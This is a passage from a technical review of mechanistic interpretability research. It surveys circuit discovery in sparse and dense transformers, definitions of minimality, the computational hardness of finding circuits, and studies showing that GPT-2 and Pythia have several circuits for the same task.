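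The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed level of performance, with every other node held at its average over the training text. They had also tried patching between pairs of prompts, which gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits. In one task, for example, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name unchanged, and the resulting circuit omits the part of the network that copies it.

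In the simplest task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
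3. The same head uses the second signal as its value. It copies the type of mark to the final token, which determines the answer.

The head's query is practically constant, so the circuit does not need to account for it. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Holding every node outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance, while removing the few nodes inside it badly damaged performance. This circuit is small, necessary and sufficient, at least for its own task, a combination that Barez and colleagues write is rare. On ordinary code, some of its nodes also respond to other things.

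The researchers put a second circuit to a more demanding test by using it to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model writes two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes a nested list correctly. Two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers found this error in the full model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Nobody had used these mistakes to find the circuit. The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, failed to reproduce most of GPT-2's errors.

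These three-step and two-step accounts took about a day of work per circuit, including removing leftover nodes by hand, and the researchers chose tasks that seemed simple. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and a further 1,217 connections belong to components that the description leaves out. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. They also report that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Part of that test replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random training text, and even this part was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

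### Sixteen times smaller, at a price

The researchers pruned a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code. At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits, using one of the sparse models trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the surviving weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense ones. In a dense network, the same weight may contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

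Sparsity makes models worse at predicting text. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both performance and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. The researchers do not expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

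They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention layer and MLP. They also trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that carried the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

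### What follows for the original network

In the Dallas experiment, replacing Haiku's representation of Texas with one of California changed its answer to Sacramento. This intervention on Haiku itself supports the claim that its answer to that prompt depends on a representation of Texas. The full diagram has weaker support because its arrows come from the replacement model and the interventions tested whole groups of features at once. The experiment does not show that Haiku uses the same route for other cities, or that it has a separate circuit for capitals. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for single inputs, like this one, from circuits for a whole task.

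The circuit for quotation marks supports much stronger claims, because it consists of the network's own weights and covers every prompt in the task. A defender of the discovery view could say that this circuit was discovered, since the zero weights were there before anyone chose a task. But the analyst still chose the performance target and the type of ablation, and a stricter target gives a larger circuit. The training method was also designed to produce a network that people can read, so finding compact circuits in it is weak evidence that ordinary networks contain them.

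Evidence about dense models is so far indirect. Sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting the same tokens, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. They also make the same mistake with long lists. A shared mechanism would explain both findings, but different mechanisms could have the same weakness. The bridges provide stronger evidence because they are used to change the dense model directly, but the experiments changed only one channel at a time. This can show that the dense model uses the type of quotation mark, but not that it has anything like the sparse model's nine edges.

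## Small networks where every circuit can be listed

The 12-node circuit for quotation marks was sufficient and necessary for its task, but the model has too many subgraphs for anyone to check whether a different one would have passed the same tests. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can check every subgraph and then ask whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, a property called identifiability.

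*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines identifiability more exactly. The analyst chooses a set of permitted explanations, a measure of error and a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were forced to 1. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on these choices as well as on the network. More precise measurements cannot break a tie between explanations, because their true average errors are equal.

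### Counting the explanations of XOR

The logical function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In February 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then listed the candidate explanations.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, a strategy they call "where-then-what". The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That gives 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. XOR has only four possible inputs, so each candidate is quick to test. The researchers found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The six hidden neurons have only 64 subsets, so some of the 85 circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections.

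Next, they counted the ways to read each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a number, so reading it as a gate's output means choosing which values stand for 0 and which for 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. Swapping the labels turns OR into NOR and AND into NAND, and later neurons then need different readings too. The choices for different neurons multiply, and the average circuit had 535.8 consistent readings. That makes about 45,500 circuit-and-reading pairs for a network with six hidden neurons.

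The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. One way to compute XOR from simpler steps is to work out "a or b" and "a and b", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "a without b" and "b without a", then check whether either is true. For each step of a candidate algorithm, the researchers looked for a group of neurons that could hold its value, then tested the resulting mapping with interchange interventions. A mapping was perfect if every intervention had the predicted effect, and minimal if it included no unnecessary neurons. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings for just two candidate algorithms.

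The number of perfect circuits grew with layer size and fell when the network was trained on several tasks at once. The researchers also searched part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits there.

Some of these extra circuits contain unnecessary connections. The whole network always counts as a perfect circuit, and adding a harmless connection to one perfect circuit gives another. Researchers can try to exclude such circuits by accepting only minimal ones. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained in the XOR study even after the researchers required both faithfulness and minimality. How many circuits the minimality requirement removes depends on how "minimal" is defined.

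### Four kinds of minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four meanings with a toy network of six parts:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = x1             v3 = x1
v4 = x1 XOR x2      v5 = x1 XOR x2
v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0

output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6 = x2
```

The output is x2, because v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5 and v6 is always 0. A circuit keeps some parts and sets the others to 0. It is faithful if it still outputs x2 on all four inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful. The last column of the table shows how many of those 16 meet each definition.

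| Kind | Requirement | Example | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part breaks the circuit when removed | All six parts | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Every part breaks the circuit when removed alone | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Every group of parts breaks the circuit when removed | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 | 1 |

Quasi-minimality excludes nothing here. Even the whole network qualifies, since removing v1 changes its output. Local minimality excludes every circuit that contains v6, which does nothing. But it accepts v1, v2 and v3 together, because removing v2 alone leaves v3 with nothing to cancel it. Removing v2 and v3 together does no harm, so this circuit is not subset-minimal. The pair v2 and v4 is, since x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2 and neither part gives x2 alone. (The paper offers v1 to v5 as an example of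 a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By its own definitions that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

A search that tries removing one part at a time, as ACDC does, can get stuck on this network. If it tries v6 first, it removes v6 and then keeps the other five parts, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though v1 alone would be enough. The paper proves that such a search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since adding v2 to v1 makes the circuit unfaithful. Language models may often lack it too, because some of their components work against each other, as the name movers and negative name movers do in GPT-2.

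Only the strictest definition leaves a single circuit, and that is a coincidence of this example. If the network had two more parts equal to x2, its output would stay the same and there would be three smallest circuits. It is also unclear why the smallest circuit should be the real one. On the description view, v1 is the most convenient summary of what the network does. A defender of the discovery view would need a further reason to prefer v1 to the pair v2 and v4, since all three feed the output in the full network.

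### Circuits with a proof attached

In the toy network, a circuit is faithful if it agrees with the network on every possible input. For image classifiers, researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of images, and a tiny change to the pixels may make the circuit and network disagree. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses this with verification software, which can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. The software tries to prove that, for any input in the range, the outputs of the network and a copy reduced to the circuit differ by no more than a set tolerance. The search for a circuit removes one part at a time and accepts a removal only if the proof succeeds.

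Each circuit covers the surroundings of three images from one class. For handwritten digits, these are all the images in which no pixel value differs by more than 0.01 from one of the three originals. The circuit's logit for the right digit must stay within 2 of the network's. The table compares certified circuits with ones that the same search found by testing only the three originals. The parts are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. (A filter is a pattern detector that a convolutional network applies at every position.)

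| Network's task | Parts in network | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the range | Size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |

The certified circuits hold throughout the range by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. They take much longer to find, about ten minutes instead of a third of a second for digits. Their size also depends on the range the analyst chooses. When each pixel in the digit images could vary by 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits held, and the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

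The researchers can also certify a circuit against different replacement values. They let the removed parts take any activations that inputs near the original image could produce, instead of setting those parts to zero or to an average. In the digit network, 58 per cent of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 56 per cent of those found with averages. The certified circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found with zeros and 19 for those found with averages.

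When a circuit has to stay faithful as both the inputs and the replacement values vary, faithfulness can be monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One condition for this is that the range for the replacement values includes the range for the inputs, so that adding a part back only restores it to a value the circuit could already tolerate. Monotonicity sometimes makes it possible to prove that a circuit is the smallest. If removing a whole group of parts destroys faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from that group. The size of the smallest set that includes a part from every such group is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. For some digit images, the ordinary one-at-a-time search had already reached this limit. The check takes thousands of proofs per image, even when it considers only groups of up to three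 neurons.

These guarantees cover only agreement in output near particular images, so a circuit certified for three pictures of a 7 may not work for other 7s. Even if a circuit is proved to be the smallest, there may be another of the same size. The largest network had 72 filters, compared with 32,923 edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small. The paper lists transformers among the major remaining challenges for verification software.

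### Why search methods cannot promise the smallest circuit

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so faster software would not remove all of it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many questions about circuits by how the computation they require grows with the size of the network. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as nodes. Many of the questions are NP-hard, so an algorithm that answered one of them in every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

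| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the network's output on one particular input? | NP-complete |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons match the network on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| How many circuits match the network on one particular input? | #P-complete, the counting counterpart of NP-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output on one particular input? | NP-complete |
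| Which circuit matches the network on one input and contains a known neuron whose removal breaks it? | Polynomial time |

A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail outside it. The counting result concerns the kind of complete list that Méloux and colleagues made for XOR, and suggests that nobody will be able to make one for an arbitrary large network.

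Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Using a shallower network doesn't seem to help either, since the problem is still hard in a related sense (W[1]-hard) when depth is treated as a small quantity. It is not known whether a fast algorithm could always find a subset-minimal circuit, with no limit on its size.

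The last question in the table is about finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which a binary search can do. The search puts the parts in a row and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, the search removes more, and if it fails, the search restores some. Each test halves the uncertain stretch, until removing one more part would break the circuit. For a graph with 32,923 edges, this takes at most 16 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain any number of useless parts, as it did in the toy network.

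Adolfi and colleagues apply this to ACDC. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why some circuits include unnecessary components and why results vary between tasks and settings.

The hardness results describe the worst case. Trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. One can also translate the NP-complete questions into SAT, a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice. Hardness also has no direct bearing on how many circuits there are. A network could have a single circuit that is very hard to find, which would fit the discovery view. The results do undermine the inference that a circuit returned by a search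 is the smallest one.

### A tie that minimality cannot break

Even a perfect search would leave some circuits tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a version of the two-pathway network that Wang and colleagues used to explain completeness. The input X is 0 or 1, the nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. There are four possible circuits, and any node outside the circuit is set to 0.

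| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three circuits (A, B and their union) pass the usual test of faithfulness, which is given in the first two rows. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out the union but leaves A and B tied. No other general preference for simple or elegant explanations can separate them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

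The last two rows add interventions on single nodes. The circuit that contains only B omits A, so it gives the wrong answer when A is forced to 1. The circuit that contains only A fails in the same way when B is forced to 1. Both are therefore incomplete, and only their union, which minimality had rejected, matches the network in every row.

Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that pass all of them. The paper therefore recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways are each sufficient, and suggests that researchers report all the remaining explanations if more than one still passes. However, more interventions may not narrow the set to one explanation, since all 159 mappings for XOR had passed interchange interventions.

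The paper favours judging explanations by their usefulness, but it does not rule out the discovery view that a network implements one particular algorithm. It argues that anyone who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that excludes the alternatives.

### From six neurons to a language model

One objection is that these examples are too small to reveal much about language models. XOR needs only two hidden neurons, one that computes x1 − x2 and one that computes x2 − x1, with negative results set to zero, so a network with six has spare capacity. Its circuits also have to be right on only four inputs, whereas a language task would test them on many more, making a wrong circuit more likely to fail. The network had fewer circuits when it learned several tasks, which supports the objection because a language model has to fit a vast number of tasks into the same weights.

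Other evidence suggests instead that language models have more candidate circuits than small networks. The number of circuits grew with layer size, and language models have enormous layers. Studies of language models also accept circuits that recover 80 or 85 per cent of the model's score. That standard admits every perfect circuit and many imperfect ones, so it should leave more candidates than the XOR study did. It is hard to predict from small networks which of these opposing effects is stronger.

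The two-pathway proof also depends on perfect symmetry, which trained networks seldom have. For example, GPT-2's name movers and their backups are not interchangeable. But the useful interventions were obvious in a network with two internal nodes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding interventions that separate the candidates is an open problem in larger networks, where redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts.

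The small networks refute the general claim that faithfulness and minimality guarantee a unique circuit, because the guarantee fails in a network with two internal nodes. To learn how often it fails in language models, researchers have to look for rival circuits in the models themselves, as Chen and colleagues did in GPT-2.

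## Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that perform the same task. They used DiscoGP, the search method that learns which edges to keep and sets everything else to zero, and changed its objective so that each new search avoids the edges chosen by earlier ones. They call this overlap-aware sheaf repulsion.

### A penalty on reused edges

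DiscoGP gives every edge a value p between 0 and 1, which works roughly like the probability of keeping that edge. The modified search adjusts these values to minimise

```
error on the task
+ λ1 × (sum of p over all edges) / (number of edges)
+ λ2 × (penalty if the rest of the network can still do the task)
+ λ3 × (sum of p over edges in earlier sheaves) / (number of edges)
```

The last term is new. It raises the penalty per unit of p from λ1 for a fresh edge to λ1 + λ3 for a reused one. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if leaving it out would add a larger penalty elsewhere.

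On indirect-object sentences, this produced sheaf A with 1,158 edges and sheaf B with 1,289. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. Of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one sheaf, 96 appear in both, which is the 4.1 per cent overlap mentioned earlier.

Chen and colleagues call this close to the overlap expected by chance, which their figures make it possible to check. Sheaf A contains 3.56 per cent of all edges and sheaf B 3.97 per cent, so the whole graph has about 32,500. If B were a random selection, 3.56 per cent of its edges would also be in A:

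```
expected shared edges = 0.0356 × 1,289 ≈ 46
expected overlap      = 46 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 46) ≈ 1.9%
```

The two sheaves therefore share about twice as many edges as random selections of the same size would, even though the search penalised reuse. Such random selections would hardly ever share more than about 65 edges.

This pair also overlaps less than others from the same study. The first two sheaves overlapped by 12.9 per cent in a series of 20 searches with the penalty, and by 18.5 per cent in a series without it, where only the random starting point changed. On eight other sets of prompts, most of them about grammar, Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate sheaves with overlaps between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent.

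The low figures apply to edges. Sheaves A and B share 64.2 per cent of their nodes, but each includes around 70 per cent of all nodes, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 54 per cent. The two sheaves mostly use the same components but connect them differently, especially in the middle and later layers.

The 20 searches with the penalty averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches are not converging on a common core, but the 11 shared edges look a good deal like one. Each sheaf keeps about 3 per cent of the edges, so the probability that a given edge would appear in all 20 by chance is practically zero. Together the sheaves covered 7,382 different edges, whereas random sets of the same sizes would have covered about 14,300. With everything else set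 to zero, the 11 shared edges still scored the right name above the wrong one in more than 90 per cent of sentences.

### A sheaf with three edges

Chen and colleagues then tried every smaller combination of those 11 edges and found three that reach 86.7 per cent accuracy:

```
input ──► first MLP ──► value of head 10.7 ──► output
```

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. It could still produce the right answer alone if it attends to every position equally, because it would then read "John" twice and "Mary" once. If each mention lowered a name's logit by 1, "John" would lose 2 and "Mary" would lose 1, leaving "Mary" ahead. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the wiring, since the three edges carry no information to the head's query or key and where it attends therefore cannot depend on the words. It would also mean that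 the sheaf makes both names less likely.

The score allows this because a sheaf counts as accurate if it assigns a higher probability to one name than to the other, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to the rest of the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues concluded that none of the three edges is essential, although their first tests suggested otherwise. Deleting the edges from the sheaves found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and searches that could not use them never exceeded 80 per cent. The researchers then split the sentences into ABBA and BABA types and, for each type, found sparse, accurate sheaves without any of the three edges.

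However, the split makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA sentences and the second in BABA sentences, so a sheaf for one type could choose the name by position alone, without detecting that "John" is repeated. The new sheaves may therefore perform two simpler tasks.

They also deleted edges from the otherwise intact model. Deleting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because the edges form a chain, which a single deletion already breaks.

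### Are the sheaves independent alternatives?

Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike the backup heads in the original circuit, the sheaves are all active when the model runs normally. But running a sheaf with everything else set to zero shows only that it can do the task, not whether the intact model uses it.

Another of their results suggests that the sheaves depend on each other's edges. When they deleted A and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, even though the rest included 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, so B is not a backup for A. Deleting B had almost the same effect, with 1,062 of A's edges still in place. Perhaps both sheaves need some of the 96 shared edges, or perhaps B works only when the edges outside it are switched off.

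They also give a mathematical reason to expect different circuits to produce nearly the same result. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sets of logits, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same logits. If enough circuits produce each result, some pairs will also share few edges.

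The proof relies on the strong assumptions that contributions are additive, although a sheaf deletes about 96 per cent of the edges, and that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. Its counting argument may also fail for GPT-2 small. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP, which gives 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If two logits are recorded for each of 78 sentences and each logit is rounded to one of two values, there are also 2¹⁵⁶ possible results. With more sentences or finer rounding, the argument no longer guarantees that two different circuits give the same result.

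### What the search has to match

The strongest sign that the score matters comes from Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The original version scores a circuit on how closely it matches the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues compared this with a version scored only on the task's answer, repeating each search from different random starting points.

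| What the search had to match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the task | 6.4% | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Full output distribution | 34.0% | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |

Matching the full distribution made the circuits much more alike. Chen and colleagues attribute this to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Another possible explanation is that more subgraphs can satisfy a looser requirement. Even under the stricter score, the least similar pair shared only about a third of their edges.

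ACDC also found different circuits when the researchers changed only the arbitrary order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still work in the same way. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to produce D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set sampled according to frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, and anyone comparing edges would have concluded that the models copy common and rare tokens differently.

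Further tests found no reliable sign of this. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also stand in for those from another. Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". In their explanation, a network often has several redundant edges, and small differences between inputs can change which ones ACDC keeps.

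To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the procedure then found differences in both structure and function. In the copying experiment, the procedure could have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also did not test whether different features inside one component handle common and rare tokens.

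In both studies, a small set of shared edges accounts for much of the performance on the task, and many of the other edges vary from search to search. But Makou and colleagues did not penalise reuse, and they studied a different task in different models. Their result makes it plausible, but does not show, that sheaves A and B share a mechanism. The three-edge sheaf almost certainly works differently from the original circuit, since it uses none of the heads that Wang and colleagues credit with detecting the repeated name.

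### Stable parts that serve every task

A circuit can also be consistent without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They call a circuit consistent if the same nodes recur across examples, and specific if it differs from the circuits for other tasks.

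The circuits were highly consistent when the nodes were attention heads and MLPs. With EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 88.6 per cent of the circuit for a single example, compared with about 4 per cent when the nodes were neurons.

For most tasks, removing the consistent components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But as described in the first section, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. MLP blocks account for much of this. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits found with EAP-IG, and the circuits for different tasks contained largely the same blocks. A researcher who repeated the search and got the same components might only have found the parts that the model needs for every task.

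### Fifteen thousand defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to study how much the conclusion depends on choices that competent analysts could reasonably make differently. The study combined six search objectives, seven types of ablation, four types of corrupted prompt, four scores, three thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random seeds, all taken from published implementations. Two of the ablation types do not use corrupted prompts, so there were 15,840 analyses in total, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold.

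A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses and how many components it involves. Mahale had in mind the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) located the behaviour in many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5 per cent) located it in a few components, mainly in the late layers.

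The circuits overlapped by an average of 14 per cent and a median of 4 per cent. Two random circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would overlap by about 0.3 per cent.

Differences in size explain much of the disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges cannot overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1 per cent. Such pairs make up about 18 per cent of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of matching size. The searches therefore find something real about the model, but a second analyst would still quite often report a different result.

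Standardising the score, the most influential single choice, lowered the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Standardising the seed, which determines the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. Studies that vary only the seed may therefore greatly underestimate how much circuits would differ between research groups.

Mahale also tested whether this was phantom specialization. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

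This is a serious objection to treating all the circuits as versions of one mechanism, but it does not contradict Makou and colleagues. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size gave the right answer about half the time, so many of them were not doing the task at all. The largest circuits gave the right answer about 95 per cent of the time, and their low kappa reflects disagreement about a small number of errors. Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits perform well on each other's inputs, which is easier than making the same mistakes.

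These findings cover only one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the work on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the study appeared.

### Evidence that circuits can be stable

Some of the variation comes from imprecise scoring of edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of it to how EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in equal steps, but an activation may change a lot in one step and very little in the next. Suppose it rises by 3 in a step where the gradient is 0, then by 1 in a step where the gradient is 2. The score changes by 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 1, by the total rise, 4, and gets 4. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the rise in its own step and gets 2.

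One experiment compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, all drawn from the same template. The circuits overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG across four models and three tasks.

Better scoring did not make circuits consistent when the wording changed. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Since a task can be worded in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it. They suggest that a task could instead be defined as the set of inputs that use the same circuit.

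Weight-sparse models did not solve the problem. In models with fewer nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The overlap may have increased simply because there were fewer connections left to use.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more stable by running it on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keeping only the components that almost always appear. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, each subset contained about 5 of the 100 prompts, and an edge had to appear in more than 90 per cent of the circuits. The resulting circuit kept 12.9 per cent of the edges and always ranked the right name above every other token. Ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent of the edges to do the same. Sheaves A and B are less than a third of the size of the certified circuit, but they only had to rank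 one name above the other.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to nine prompts will not change the decision about any certified edge. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because nine changes could reduce an edge's share of the votes from 90 to about 53 per cent, which is still a majority but no longer enough for certification. The guarantee also does not cover changes to the ablation, score or search method.

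In tests on an image network, the circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds overlapped by 97.3 per cent on average. Anani and colleagues describe this stability as "by construction", because the method leaves out components whose membership is uncertain.

The best evidence of stability without such filtering comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026). The study used pairs of phrases such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should be a thing or event. The score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 nouns for things and events. The study ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three larger models, using three different samples of phrases for each. Within each model, the circuits from different samples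 overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent.

They also looked for a second circuit by deleting the first one and searching again. In GPT-2 small, the best circuit in the remaining network had a faithfulness of only 0.0004. Deleting just the 20 most important connections had nearly the same effect, with a best faithfulness of 0.02.

This result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different tests. Chen and colleagues' penalty allowed the second sheaf to reuse 96 edges, whereas Punzo and colleagues allowed no reuse. Chen and colleagues also found that the rest of GPT-2 did no better than guessing when they deleted a whole sheaf, and that their searches failed on the full set of sentences when three particular edges were unavailable. In both studies, the task depended on a small number of connections.

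Punzo and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are unique. When they prompted the models to continue with names instead of common nouns, a new search found circuits that overlapped only about 40 to 70 per cent with the originals.

### Why the overlaps differ so much

The studies changed different things between searches, and this accounts for much of the range.

| Study | What changed between searches | Units compared | Overlap |
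|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Template, across the two groups | Edges | Almost none |
| Mahale | Seven analytic choices | Edges | 4% (median) |
| Chen and colleagues | Random start, with a penalty on reuse | Edges | 4.1% (sheaves A and B) |
| Chen and colleagues | Random start only | Edges | 18.5% (one pair) |
| Li and Subramani | Search method | Heads and MLPs | 23% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Nouns or names as answers | Edges | About 40–70% |
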